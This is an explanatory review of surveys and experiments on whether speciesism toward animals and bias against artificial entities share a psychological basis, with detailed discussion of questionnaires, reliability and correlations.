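# Speciesism and moral concern for AI: what surveys and experiments show about a link

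## Why attitudes to animals and to AI might be linked

Most people give animals less moral weight than humans, and most give artificial entities less still. Artificial entities, called "AI" here for short, are robots, AI programs and simulated brains, whether real or imagined. Psychologists have measured attitudes to animals since the early 1990s, and a smaller group has more recently asked similar questions about AI. People who give animals less weight because they are not human may discount AI for the same psychological reason. In that case, people who come to care more about animals should also become more willing to care about AI.

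Much of the evidence comes from the psychologist Lucius Caviola and from the Sentience Institute, a research organisation in New York. The institute has a practical stake in whether the two attitudes are linked. *Psychological Perspectives Relevant to Artificial Sentience* (Pauketat, 2021) explains that the institute sees wider moral concern as a key way to reduce the risk of suffering on a vast scale, particularly among future artificial minds.

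### The basic concepts

Moral concern is the weight a person thinks a being's interests deserve for its own sake. Someone who takes a limping stray dog to the vet because it is in pain shows moral concern for the dog. A person's moral circle is made up of the beings they have moral concern for. One person's circle might have family at the centre, strangers and dogs further out, wasps near the edge, and objects such as toasters outside it. Psychologists call the width of the circle moral expansiveness.

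Sentience is the capacity for positive and negative experiences. A dog that steps on a hot stove feels pain, whereas a thermostat, as far as anyone can tell, detects heat without feeling anything. In *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, Harris and Anthis (2021) reviewed 294 academic works and found that scholars seemed to use sentience or consciousness more often than any other criterion for whether an artificial entity matters morally.

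Mind attribution is the judgement that a being has mental capacities, whether or not it does. Psychologists usually divide these capacities into experience (feeling) and agency (thinking and self-control). For example, someone who believes that a chess program plans its moves but does not mind losing is attributing agency to it, but not experience. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), summarising earlier research, reports that people attribute moderate agency and little experience to AIs in general.

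Speciesism means giving a being less moral weight because of its species, and antispeciesism is the rejection of this. In the standard example, pigs and dogs have similar mental and emotional capacities, as Caviola, Everett and Faber (2018) point out in *The Moral Standing of Animals*, yet Western societies raise pigs in factories and treat dogs as family. The three researchers argue that people value animals less partly because of species itself, and not only because animals are less intelligent, cannot return moral favours or suffer less. They note that most people would probably put a human with very severe mental disabilities above a chimpanzee, even knowing that the chimpanzee has greater cognitive abilities. This comparison fairly effectively rules out intelligence and reciprocity as the whole explanation, but is less effective for suffering because, as the researchers concede, people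 may underrate what animals feel.

Substratism is giving a being less moral weight because its mind runs on non-biological material. *The Importance of Artificial Sentience* (Harris, 2021) describes a patient whose doctors replace failing neurons with chips that do exactly the same job, a few thousand at a time, until no biological neuron is left. The patient feels, thinks and acts as before. A relative would be a substratist if they agreed that the patient still feels everything but now cared less about the patient's pain because chips produce it. A relative who instead believes the feelings vanished with the last neuron may be wrong about minds, but need not be a substratist.

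A person can be indifferent to a being either because they deny that it feels or because they accept that it feels but give this little weight. Caviola (2025), in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, notes that people often treat animals badly while recognising their sentience. With AI, most people doubt that there is any feeling at all. Little concern for pigs and little concern for machines may therefore rest on different judgements. Caviola also describes people who refuse to harm a robot or chatbot even though they do not think it is sentient, some because they feel that harming it would reflect badly on their own character.

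### Where the expectation of a link came from

Philosophers made the connection before psychologists did. In the 1970s, critics of the way humans treat animals brought the word "speciesism" into use to draw a parallel with racism and sexism. They argued that in each case people give an individual's interests less weight because of the group it belongs to. Bostrom (2001), in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, extended the parallel to machines. He wrote that if a mind's material makes no difference to how it functions or to its consciousness, the material has no moral significance, and "carbon-chauvinism is objectionable on the same grounds as racism."

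These are claims about what makes an attitude wrong, but Caviola and colleagues drew a testable claim from the animal version. If speciesism is a prejudice like racism, people who score high on one should tend to score high on the other, and the same underlying attitudes should drive both. The researchers could build on two older findings. People who are prejudiced against one group tend to be prejudiced against others, a pattern called generalised prejudice. People who score high on social dominance orientation (SDO), a questionnaire measure of preference for some groups ranking above others, also tend to look down on many human groups. In 2016 the psychologists Kristof Dhont, Gordon Hodson and Ana Leite proposed that the beliefs which make a hierarchy among humans seem legitimate do the same for the hierarchy of humans over animals.

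A few years later, Pauketat extended the idea from animals to AI, describing substratism as the devaluing of artificial entities through a process similar to speciesism. In *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, Pauketat and Anthis (2022) then explicitly said they expected social-psychological principles from human-animal relations to extend to human-AI relations. They based this on research since the 1990s in which people applied to computers the social rules they use with one another, and on writers who had noticed that the projected treatment of robots in law and industry closely resembles the treatment of animals. Among other things, they expected people high in SDO to give AI less moral consideration.

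In *Extending Perspective Taking to Non-Human Animals and Artificial Entities*, Ladak, Wilks and Anthis (2023) collected further parallels from earlier experiments. How much people discriminate against robots depends on whether the experimenter presents the robots as members of their own group. Contact with robots can also make people more willing to interact with them, much as contact improves relations between human groups.

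Such experiments can show that the same kind of process, favouring one's own side, occurs in both domains, but not that it is strong in the same people. Football supporters and patriots both favour their own side, yet someone could be a fierce supporter and an indifferent patriot. A link between speciesism and substratism requires that people high in one tend to be high in the other, and only data on both attitudes in the same people can show that.

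### How researchers express a link in numbers

Researchers usually measure the link between two attitudes with the correlation, written r, which expresses how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. They first convert each person's score on each questionnaire into standard deviations above or below the average. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average. They then multiply each person's two converted scores and average the products over everyone. If people who score above average on one questionnaire usually score above average on the other, most products are positive and so is r. The value of r ranges from -1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.

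Among the 271 Americans in the first experiment by Ladak and colleagues, speciesism and moral concern for farmed pigs correlated at r = -.62, so the more speciesist a person was, the less they tended to care about pigs. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other, here about 38 per cent. By a common rule of thumb, psychologists call a correlation of .10 small, .30 medium and .50 large. Small correlations can easily arise by chance. With 300 respondents, as in the survey by Pauketat and Anthis, a correlation must reach about .11 in either direction to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

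A correlation between two attitudes may only reflect something else that goes with both. Researchers therefore also report a standardised coefficient, written β: the change in an outcome, in standard deviations, that goes with one standard deviation of a predictor when they hold other predictors fixed. With two predictors the formula is short. Let the outcome be substratism and the predictors speciesism and SDO. Then

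β for speciesism = (r between speciesism and substratism − r between SDO and substratism × r between SDO and speciesism) ÷ (1 − the square of r between SDO and speciesism).

Suppose, with invented figures, that speciesism and substratism correlate at .40 and that each correlates at .50 with SDO. In a regression predicting substratism from speciesism and SDO, the β for speciesism is (.40 − .25) ÷ .75, or .20. Among people with the same SDO, those one standard deviation higher in speciesism are, on average, a fifth of a standard deviation higher in substratism. If speciesism and substratism correlated at .25 instead, the β would be zero.

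That zero would mean that the two attitudes were related but that SDO accounted for the whole connection, as one would expect if SDO were their common source. Neither number shows whether either attitude causes the other.

### Three hypotheses

The strongest possibility is that a single disposition produces both attitudes. Two candidates are SDO and belief in human superiority. In *Technoism*, Joerling, Heuvinck and colleagues (2023) trace a prejudice against technology to the second, in which people disregard how well a machine performs because they consider humans superior in general. Their work concerns judgements of performance, so applying the idea to moral weight is a further step. But a person who believes humans are superior would have the same grounds for looking down on animals as on AI.

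At the other extreme, the two attitudes have separate causes. Many causes apply to only one of them. People who eat meat have a motive to think that farm animals feel little, and Caviola and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged animals less capable of suffering when they classed them as food. Few people have a similar reason to play down a chatbot's mind, although Caviola expects that such reasons could appear if recognising sentient AI became expensive. Unlike farm animals, AI can threaten jobs and the sense that humans are unique. Many people also think that feeling requires flesh and blood, which counts against machines but not mammals.

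An intermediate hypothesis is that the two attitudes partly share a basis. General traits, such as social dominance orientation (SDO) or a readiness to see minds in other beings, would influence both attitudes, while factors such as meat-eating would influence only attitudes to animals and factors such as fear of job losses only attitudes to AI. The hypotheses make different predictions.

| Hypothesis | Correlation between the two attitudes | Predictors | Effect on one attitude of changing the other |
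| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One shared basis | High, near the ceiling that measurement error sets | The same traits predict both, about equally well | A similar shift in the same direction |
| Partly shared basis | Clearly above zero, well below the ceiling | Some traits predict both, others only one | A smaller shift, or one that depends on the method |
| Separate bases | Near zero | Different traits predict each | None |

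The correlation has a ceiling below 1 because questionnaires are noisy, even when two of them measure the same attitude. The speciesism questionnaire that Caviola's team built had an internal consistency of .81, where 1 would be perfect. If a substratism questionnaire were equally consistent, the highest correlation to expect between the two would be about .81.

Attitudes can also be logically connected without being highly correlated. Moral philosophers have argued that an antispeciesist must become a vegetarian on ethical grounds. But among the 1,108 Americans with whom Caviola and colleagues developed their questionnaire, speciesism and ethical vegetarianism were distinct attitudes, with a correlation of only -.35. Since two views about animals can be only modestly correlated, a modest correlation between views about animals and views about machines would not be surprising.

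Experiments that change an attitude give better evidence about causes than correlations do. In a 2012 study by Brock Bastian and other psychologists, pointing out similarities between animals and humans reduced speciesism and increased concern for marginalised human groups. A similar experiment could raise concern for animals and measure whether concern for AI changes, or the reverse. Finding no change would be harder to interpret than finding one. A story about one pig's misery may increase concern for pigs without changing the reader's preference for hierarchy. In that case, attitudes to AI would stay the same even if that preference influenced concern for both animals and AI. Pauketat also raises the possibility that people have a limited capacity for concern about nonhumans. Extra concern for AI might then reduce concern for animals, and the two attitudes could move in opposite directions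 despite having a common source.

### Shared causes and shared justification

Whether two attitudes have the same cause is a psychological question, and answering it does not settle the ethical question of whether either is justified. Suppose a man discounts the suffering of pigs because he likes bacon and would rather not think about slaughter. He also discounts the suffering of a simulated human brain, which he accepts can suffer, because machines make him uneasy. These causes are unrelated, but neither gives him a reason to think the suffering matters less, so both attitudes may be unjustified. Now suppose a woman despises anything unlike a human being, including pigs and pocket calculators. Her attitudes have a single cause, but she wrongs only the pig, because the calculator has no interests to neglect.

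Philosophers have built arguments on that kind of difference. *Speciesism & Sentientism* compares speciesism with sentientism, the view that only conscious beings count morally. It finds that the main argument against speciesism does not carry over to sentientism, because some nonhumans clearly have interests, while no non-conscious entity clearly does. How far this excuses indifference to an AI depends on whether that AI is conscious. The ethical questions about animals and AI can also be linked even if people's attitudes to them are not. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, observe that if sentience is central to moral standing, insects and near-future AI systems both raise the possibility that their interests could outweigh human ones.

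Caviola and colleagues suggest that evidence linking speciesism to other prejudices can strengthen the philosophical case that it is a prejudice too. This is right in a limited sense. If someone's low opinion of pigs turns out to come from a general liking for hierarchy, the strength of that opinion is poor evidence that pigs matter little, and the same would be true of a low opinion of sentient machines. But an opinion that comes from a bad source can still be correct.

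## How speciesism, bias against AI and moral concern are measured

The most widely used speciesism questionnaire has six statements, and the first substratism questionnaire has six closely matching ones about artificial beings. The correlation between the two therefore depends partly on the statements' content and on how people respond to similar statements.

### The Speciesism Scale

Caviola and colleagues built the Speciesism Scale because they thought earlier questionnaires about animals mixed moral views with factual beliefs. One earlier questionnaire item calls most cosmetics research on animals "unnecessary and invalid", so a person who considers the research scientifically sound but cruel has no good way to answer. Some items about animal experiments also divided antispeciesists. Among them, a utilitarian might accept an experiment that saves many lives, whereas someone who thinks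 harming others is always wrong would reject it, even though neither gives animals less weight because of their species.

The researchers drafted new statements, adapted others from older questionnaires and took comments from experts, including Peter Singer, the philosopher who popularised the term "speciesism". They gave 27 statements to American respondents and used factor analysis, which groups statements that people tend to answer alike. Statements about food, such as whether eating fish is wrong, formed a separate group, which the researchers left out. They avoided statements that depend on factual beliefs, such as whether a pig can suffer as much as a human baby. They also cut statements that overlapped with others, such as one about hunting for sport, because the scale already had one about circuses.

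Respondents rate each of the six remaining statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Two are general claims, that "morally, animals always count for less than humans" and that humans may use animals however they like. Three are about whether it is acceptable to keep animals in circuses, to trade them like possessions, and to use them in medical experiments that nobody would do on a human. The last is that chimpanzees should have basic legal rights, and the researchers reverse its score because agreeing with it shows less speciesism. A person's score is the average of the six.

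Suppose a woman answers 6 on whether animals always count for less, 2 on using them however we like, 2 on circuses, 4 on trade and 5 on medical experiments. She also answers 6 on chimpanzees' rights, which is reverse-scored as 8 − 6, or 2. The six scores add up to 21, so her average is 3.5, slightly below the American respondents' average of 3.64.

Caviola and colleagues deliberately kept some statements about real practices to reveal inconsistencies, since people may agree in the abstract that species is morally irrelevant and still approve of hunting. The researchers accepted that answers to such statements can also depend on factual beliefs. For example, two people who care equally about elephants can disagree about circuses because one of them thinks circus elephants live well.

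Psychologists usually check that the statements in a questionnaire belong together with Cronbach's alpha (α), a measure of internal consistency. It rises with the number of statements, n, and with the average correlation between them, r̄. If the answers to each statement vary by the same amount, then

α = n × r̄ ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r̄).

The Speciesism Scale has an α of .81, which implies that its statements correlate with one another at about .42 on average. Of 677 people who filled in the scale, 333 did so again four weeks later. Their two scores correlated at .88, so whatever the scale measures is fairly stable over a month.

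### The first substratism questionnaire

Ladak and colleagues adapted the Speciesism Scale to measure attitudes to artificial entities in an experiment where people read about a simulated brain working in a factory. They defined "artificial beings" for the participants and changed the scale's first statement to "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans". They kept the seven-point answers and the one reverse-scored statement.

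The substratism statements were more consistent with one another (α = .92) than the original speciesism statements were in the team's companion experiment about a farmed pig (α = .86). By the formula above, the average correlation between statements was about .66 for substratism and .51 for speciesism. One plausible reason is that people have separate opinions about using animals in circuses and in medical research, but only one overall opinion about machines. If so, a high α may reflect how little people have thought about AI as much as how well the questionnaire works.

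People with higher substratism scores reported less moral concern for simulated brains (r = -.67), so the questionnaire measures something relevant. Ladak and colleagues wrote that the questionnaire still needed more development, and an eight-item substratism scale followed in 2026. Their two experiments used separate samples, so they provide no correlation between speciesism and substratism.

*Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) surveyed 1,232 Americans using a shorter version with only two statements: that artificial beings always count for less than humans, and that humans may use them however they want.

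When reworded for AI, the scale again mixes moral views with factual beliefs, a problem Caviola's team had tried to remove. Pauketat and Anthis, who used the six-item version, told respondents that artificial beings were "intelligent entities built by humans", such as robots, virtual copies of human brains and problem-solving programs. That definition doesn't imply that they feel, so someone who merely doubts that machines feel could agree that artificial beings count for less and get a higher substratism score. The problem is smaller for animals because few people doubt that a chimpanzee feels pain.

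### Moral expansiveness and mind attribution

Other questionnaires measure concern across many beings at once. *Moral expansiveness short form* (Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, 2018) describes the Moral Expansiveness Scale, in which people place each of 30 entities in one of four zones. An entity scores 3 in the inner circle, where a person feels responsible for its welfare, 2 in the outer circle, 1 on the fringes of moral concern, and 0 outside the boundary, where feeling concern would be "extreme or nonsensical". There are three entities from each of ten categories, which include family, villains, animals and plants.

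For the short form, Crimston and colleagues chose the entity that best represented each category in a pilot survey: a family member, a fellow citizen, somebody with different religious beliefs, a charity worker, a mentally challenged person, a murderer, a dolphin, a fish, an old-growth forest and an apple tree. Total scores range from 0 to 30. Their American respondents' average placements add up to about 17, and the apple tree scored higher on average than the murderer.

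A high total need not mean low speciesism. A person who put all six humans, including the murderer, in the inner circle and left every animal and plant outside would score 18, which is above the average. The choice of entities also affects who scores high. The full scale correlated at -.25 with economic conservatism, and the short form at only -.08. Crimston and colleagues attribute the difference to the short form's omission of politically divisive entities such as refugees and terrorists.

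Neither version includes AI, so Pauketat and Anthis used a 12-entity version that included robots. This version covers more of the moral circle, but its total score already includes concern for AI, which complicates any comparison of that score with concern for AI. Leaving robots out of the total before calculating the correlation would solve this.

Researchers can also ask people directly how much moral concern they should show for a group. Ladak and colleagues did this for several groups, including dogs, rocks and family, on a scale from 1 (none at all) to 7 (a great deal). Someone can give both dogs and humans a 7 on this scale, whereas on the expansiveness scale only beings for which a person accepts some responsibility get the top score.

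To measure mind attribution, Pauketat and Anthis asked respondents to rate how far AI has each of six capacities, on a slider from 0 to 100. Three concerned thinking, such as "thinking analytically", and three concerned emotion, such as "having feelings". Respondents answered once for the AI of 2021 and once for future AI. The researchers averaged the six answers into a single score, which can hide the difference between agency (thinking) and experience (feeling). Someone who gives AI 100 for every thinking item and 0 for every emotion item scores 50, and so does someone who answers 50 throughout. The difference matters morally because only experience would normally give anyone a reason to worry about harming an AI. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* links agency with the capacity to do right or wrong, and experience with the capacity to be treated rightly or wrongly.

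| Questionnaire | Items | α | Correlation with a later retest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speciesism Scale (Caviola and colleagues) | 6 | .81 to .90 | .88 after four weeks |
| Substratism (Ladak and colleagues; Pauketat and Anthis) | 6 | .92; .89 | No retest |
| Moral Expansiveness Scale, full (Crimston and colleagues) | 30 | .94 | No retest |
| Moral Expansiveness Scale, short (Crimston and colleagues) | 10 | .84 | .61 after five weeks |
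| Mind attribution to current AI (Pauketat and Anthis) | 6 | .82 | No retest |

### The dispute over what the Speciesism Scale measures

In August 2026, Piazza argued in *Rethinking the Measurement of Speciesism* that the Speciesism Scale mostly fails to measure speciesism. In Singer's sense, speciesism is a failure to give equal consideration to equal interests. If a horse and a person feel the same pain, a speciesist treats the horse's pain as less important. Piazza counts five of the scale's six statements as measures of approval for using animals. Only the remaining statement, that animals always count for less, comes close to a judgement about equality. The count is fair, although the statement on chimpanzees' legal rights is less clearly about using animals than the one on circuses. Piazza also cites a 2021 Spanish study in which scores on the scale correlated very highly with scores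 on an older measure of support for using animals.

Psychologists would like to know how far speciesism causes people to support factory farming or animal testing. Piazza's main worry is that if their speciesism score is largely a measure of such support, it will predict support very well but explain little. He would prefer statements such as one he used in 2015, that human interests should always take priority when they conflict with those of animals. He also suggests asking whether killing whales for food is worse than killing sharks. However, someone might say yes because they think whales suffer more, which is a factual belief and not a sign of speciesism.

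Piazza was replying to *Rethinking the Measurement of Speciesism*, a February comment by Schenk, Agranov and colleagues (2026) with the same main title. It described speciesism as an umbrella term and recommended measures that reflect its different forms. Studies differ in which animals they ask about, whether they compare animals with humans or with one another, and whether they ask about moral worth or treatment. Attitudes to worth and treatment don't always match. Many people care about animals but eat them, while others rank humans higher but object to exploiting animals. Schenk and colleagues therefore want a broader instrument that covers both worth and treatment. Piazza calls the broader usage "concept creep" and wants to keep the word "speciesism" for inequality alone.

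The two sides differ less than they seem to when the aim is a comparison with AI. Both think that approving of a practice is different from judging moral worth, and a questionnaire that scores the two separately would suit both sides. Schenk and colleagues also recommend separating principles from practices, for example by asking whether it is wrong to let animals suffer for human gain instead of asking about laboratories. Researchers could ask almost the same question about sentient AI.

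Approval of use is much harder to compare. People's views on using animals are linked to how they live, especially to whether they eat meat. The Speciesism Scale does not mention food, but among 242 Americans in a later study by Caviola and colleagues, the 14 vegetarians scored 1.77 standard deviations lower than everyone else. Some of them may have given up meat because they rejected speciesism. But meat eaters have a motive to play down animals' feelings, and it probably also leads some of them to approve of using animals. That motive does not apply to AI, so it can raise a person's speciesism score without affecting their substratism score. The two scores would then correlate less strongly than the underlying judgements about moral worth.

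Approval of using AI is also weaker evidence of a person's values. Someone who agrees that humans can use artificial beings however they want may be thinking of a robot vacuum cleaner that feels nothing.

### How similar wording can inflate a correlation

Some people tend to agree with questionnaire statements regardless of their content. On both the speciesism and the substratism questionnaires, agreement raises the score for five statements and lowers it for one. A person who answers every statement one point too high gains five points and loses one, so their average rises by two-thirds of a point on both questionnaires. If this habit accounted for a tenth of the variation in each score, the two scores would correlate at .10 even if the attitudes themselves were unrelated.

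Reversing half the statements is the obvious remedy, but it can go wrong. Pauketat and Anthis wrote six statements about taking action over AI rights, three for protecting AI and three for protecting people from it. They expected respondents who agreed with the first three to disagree with the other three. Instead, people who said they would join an online campaign against discrimination towards robots also tended to say they would sign a petition to protect people from robots. Pauketat and Anthis dropped the statements about protecting people and suggested that respondents had been confused. A habit of agreeing, or a general willingness to support petitions and campaigns, would produce the same pattern.

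Both questionnaires measure whether people think something counts for less than humans, which makes a correlation between their scores harder to interpret. Suppose two people give pigs and robots the same modest weight, but one of them has a much higher regard for humans. That person will agree more strongly with both statements, so differences like this make the scores rise and fall together even though the two people don't differ in how much they value pigs or robots. The resulting correlation could be a side effect of the wording. It is also what one would expect if belief in human superiority is a common cause of speciesism and substratism, as has been proposed. The questionnaires alone cannot settle which explanation is right.

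Questions that leave humans out would help. The AIMS survey asked whether sentient AIs, animals and the environment each "deserve to be included in the moral circle", and whether the welfare of each is among the most important social issues. Because the questions are worded alike, a habit of agreeing could still inflate the correlations. But the questions about the environment can help show whether concern for AI is linked to concern for animals in particular. If answers about AI correlated as strongly with answers about the environment as with answers about animals, there would be little reason to think so.

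### How unreliable questionnaires weaken a correlation

Random error has the opposite effect. A person may misread a statement or hesitate between a 3 and a 4, and such errors in one questionnaire are usually unrelated to errors in another. They spread the scores out without making them rise and fall together, and so they lower the correlation. Psychologists call the share of the variation in scores that is free of random error the reliability of a questionnaire, and often use α as an estimate of it. The correlation they observe is then

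observed r = true r × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second).

To estimate the true correlation, they divide the observed one by the square root.

Pauketat and Anthis measured human-centred social norms by asking respondents how far they agreed that most people important to them eat meat, think that robots cannot have feelings, and so on. This questionnaire had low reliability, with an α of .46 for five statements and .55 after the researchers removed one. The questionnaire on whether considerations such as fairness apply to AI was much more reliable, with an α of .91. If the two measures correlated at .20, correcting for their unreliability would raise the correlation to about .28 (.20 divided by .71, the square root of .55 × .91). The variation they share would rise from 4 to about 8 per cent.

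The corrected correlation of .28 is uncertain. Among the 283 people whom Pauketat and Anthis analysed, an observed correlation of .20 would have had a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly .09 to .31. The correction widens that interval to about .12 to .44, so it raises the estimate without making it more precise. The α of .55 may also be low because having friends who eat meat has little to do with having friends who doubt that robots feel, rather than because of random error. In that case the questionnaire does not measure a single norm, and the corrected correlation does not describe a relation between two real things.

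The correction matters much less for the main comparison. With α at .86 for speciesism and .92 for substratism, an observed correlation of .40 would rise only to .45. If a study using these questionnaires found a correlation near zero, random measurement error would be a poor explanation.

The short expansiveness scale is internally consistent (α = .84), but people's totals correlated at only .61 with their totals five weeks later, as people move entities between circles from one month to the next. The second figure is more relevant to questions about lasting dispositions.

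The correction assumes that the errors in the two questionnaires are unrelated, which isn't true when their wording is similar. If a habit of agreeing contributes to both scores, it raises the observed correlation, and it also raises α by making people's answers more consistent. The correction doesn't remove this inflation, and dividing by the square root makes the correlation larger still.

### Asking about beings that respondents have never met

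Everyone who fills in the Speciesism Scale has seen animals, but few people have met anything like the simulated brain in Ladak and colleagues' experiment. Participants rated the story about the brain 2.51 out of 5 for believability on average, compared with 4.32 for the story about the pig. Pauketat and Anthis's respondents said they dealt with robots or AI, or read or watched something about them, only a few times a year on average.

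In the AIMS survey, about 17 per cent of respondents chose "No opinion" on questions about the treatment of sentient AI, compared with 4 per cent on the questions about animals. Pauketat and colleagues counted these answers as a 4, the middle of the scale, when calculating averages and correlations. They reasonably argued that leaving these people out would shrink the sample and might bias it. But this gives a person who has never thought about AI the same score as one who has thought about it and is undecided, which can distort the correlation with views on animals.

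Those who do answer may have different things in mind, since "artificial beings" covers both a chess program and a copy of a human brain. The AIMS survey therefore also asked about moral concern for each of eleven kinds of AI, from factory robots to exact digital copies of human brains.

The survey's other questions about moral treatment mostly specified that the AI was sentient. This lets people who doubt that any sentient AI exists say that they would care about one. But the questions are harder to answer for people who think sentient AI is impossible. Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge that the survey probably implied it was possible, and that such people may have tried to give a reasonable answer anyway. These respondents may support respect for sentient AI in principle and still oppose rights for any AI that people actually build.

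Ladak and colleagues warn that when participants judge several groups in a row, their earlier answers may influence their later ones. Someone without a settled view who has just said that pigs deserve concern may feel that consistency requires some concern for robots too. The survey itself would then produce part of the correlation it was meant to detect. Asking the two sets of questions a few weeks apart would reduce this risk. Since speciesism scores change so little in a month, the delay should only slightly reduce the accuracy of the answers about animals.

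## Surveys of who cares about AI

Pauketat and Anthis wanted to know what distinguishes people who give AI moral consideration from those who do not. They recruited 300 Americans through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and analysed the answers of the 283 who passed an attention check. They preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis beforehand, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards. On average the respondents were 34 years old and fairly liberal, and 39 per cent owned some kind of robot or AI device.

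The respondents did not fill in the Speciesism Scale, so the study cannot show how closely speciesism and substratism correlate. It does offer some less direct evidence, because respondents placed a chimpanzee and a chicken in their moral circle, reported their diet, and could give part of their payment to charities, two of which protect animals.

### What goes with excluding AI from justice

The predictors explained the exclusion of AI from justice better than they explained any other outcome in the study. Respondents rated three statements, including that considerations of fairness apply to artificial beings too, and the researchers reversed the scores so that higher ones meant more exclusion. The average was 5.00 on a scale from 1 to 7, so the typical respondent leaned towards excluding AI.

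Pauketat and Anthis entered the predictors into a regression in six steps, starting with the most general. Demographics such as age, politics and diet came first and accounted for 13 per cent of the variation in exclusion. Two habits of thought, planning for the future and thinking abstractly, added nothing. SDO and being a science-fiction fan raised the total to 24 per cent, with almost all of the increase due to science fiction. Broad outlooks, such as openness to new experiences and a sense of being a global citizen, raised it to 45 per cent. Attitudes to technology, including substratism, raised it to 64 per cent, and emotions towards AI raised it to 70 per cent.

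The table gives the main predictors' coefficients for exclusion of AI (third column) and for the width of a person's moral circle (fourth column). A minus sign means less exclusion, and so more concern for AI, in the third column, but a narrower circle in the fourth.

| Predictor | Step | β for excluding AI from justice | β for a wide moral circle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Substratism | 5 | .48 | -.18 |
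| Techno-animism (belief that technology can have a spirit) | 4 | -.38 | .02 |
| Being a science-fiction fan | 3 | -.36 | .07 |
| Positive emotions towards AI | 6 | -.29 | .08 |
| Global citizenship | 4 | -.16 | .23 |
| Human-centred social norms | 4 | .15 | -.09 |
| Seeing humans and AI as connected | 5 | -.15 | .00 |
| Diet that restricts animal products | 1 | -.04 | .07 |
| Thinking abstractly | 2 | .00 | .19 |

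Each coefficient comes from the step at which its predictor entered the model, so it adjusts for earlier predictors but not later ones. The coefficient for science-fiction fans, for example, might shrink if the researchers also controlled for substratism. Ranking the predictors by the size of their coefficients is therefore risky.

The largest coefficient, .48 for substratism, is probably the least informative, because the predictor and the outcome measure similar attitudes. Someone who has just agreed that humans may use artificial beings however they want can hardly then agree that fairness applies to those beings. The overlap is only partial, since a person could rank AI below humans and still think it deserves fair treatment, but it accounts for a good part of the result.

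The index of positive emotions has a milder form of the same problem. It averages respect, admiration, compassion, awe and excitement, and compassion for a being is hard to separate from moral concern for it. Techno-animism is also close to the outcome, because a person who thinks that artificial beings contain a spirit is already partway to treating them as things that one can wrong.

The measure of science-fiction fandom has no such overlap, since statements like "I am glad to be a sci-fi fan" have nothing to do with minds or morals. Yet people who agreed with them were clearly less inclined to exclude AI. Stories about robots may create sympathy for robots, or people who already like robots may choose such stories. There is little reason to expect a love of science fiction to make anyone more concerned about animals such as pigs, so it seems to influence only attitudes to AI.

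Fear of AI did not predict exclusion, although it is a more obvious candidate for a cause that applies only to machines. The coefficients for seeing AI as a threat to jobs and safety (.06) and as a threat to what makes humans distinctive (.01) were not significant. Pauketat and Anthis suggest that such threats may matter only when something brings them to mind, such as reading about robots that replace workers. The questionnaire about human distinctiveness was also unreliable (α = .50), so the study could have missed a real effect.

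The coefficient of .15 for human-centred norms is harder to interpret, because the questionnaire covered both eating meat and denying feelings to robots. The result would be a small sign of a link between attitudes to animals and to AI if it came from the meat question, but not if it came from the robot question. In the AIMS survey, Pauketat and colleagues asked only the robot question, and respondents who thought that the people close to them denied feelings to robots reported more moral concern for various AIs, not less. The researchers declined to interpret this and warned that single questions are unstable. Still, the finding doesn't support the idea that the robot question produced the earlier result.

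### Whether a wide moral circle takes in AI

In the survey by Pauketat and Anthis, people with wider moral circles cared slightly more about AI, as would be expected if people differ in how widely they extend their concern. Moral expansiveness correlated at .08 with attributing a mind to the AI of 2021, which was not statistically significant, and at .16 with attributing one to future AI. The correlation was .24 with willingness to campaign for AI rights, -.26 with excluding AI from justice and .30 with support for policies that protect AI. Even at .30, the strongest of these correlations, the two measures share only 9 per cent of their variation.

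The questionnaires could produce much higher correlations. Exclusion, campaigning, policy support and the value respondents placed on future AIs' feelings all correlated with one another at between .72 and .81 in absolute value. Random error explains little of the difference, because correcting for the reliability of both questionnaires would raise the correlation of .30 only to about .36.

An error in the opposite direction may be larger, since robots and AI were two of the twelve entities in the expansiveness total. Suppose the combined score for these two had a standard deviation of 1.5 and correlated at .60 with support for AI policies. Both figures are guesses, but the total's standard deviation is known to be 4.78. Even if the other ten placements were uncorrelated with policy support, the total would correlate with it at .60 × 1.5 ÷ 4.78, or about .19. On these assumptions, well over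 half of the correlation of .30 would come from including AI in both measures.

The two kinds of concern also had different predictors. Science-fiction fans and techno-animists were much less likely to exclude AI but did not have significantly wider moral circles. People who thought abstractly, for example by describing eating as "getting nutrition" and not as "chewing and swallowing", had wider circles but were no less likely to exclude AI. Global citizenship came closest to predicting both, but its coefficient for exclusion lost significance when the researchers corrected for the number of tests, as did substratism's coefficient for the width of the circle. Together the predictors accounted for 17 per cent of the variation in moral expansiveness, but thirty predictors would account for about 11 per cent by chance in a sample of 282 people.

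Exclusion of AI also varied with age, while the width of the moral circle did not differ significantly between generations. Respondents aged 42 and over excluded AI more than younger ones did. On the seven-point scale, the averages were 4.85 for Generation Z, 4.78 for millennials, 5.52 for Generation X and 5.68 for baby boomers. Pauketat and Anthis had not planned this comparison, and only 22 respondents were baby boomers, so the result needs repeating with a larger sample.

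The total score depends mostly on how people feel about humans such as neighbours, refugees and murderers, because half of the twelve entities were human and only two, the chimpanzee and the chicken, were animals. A weak correlation with the total therefore does not show that concern for animals and concern for AI are weakly linked.

A factor analysis of the moral circle placements and the study's other questions about AI produced six groups. One group included chimpanzees, chickens and five kinds of human (neighbours, people of a different religion, charity workers, refugees and murderers). Another included robots, AI and apple trees. People who put chickens near the centre of their moral circle thus tended to put refugees there too, but this was largely unrelated to where they put robots.

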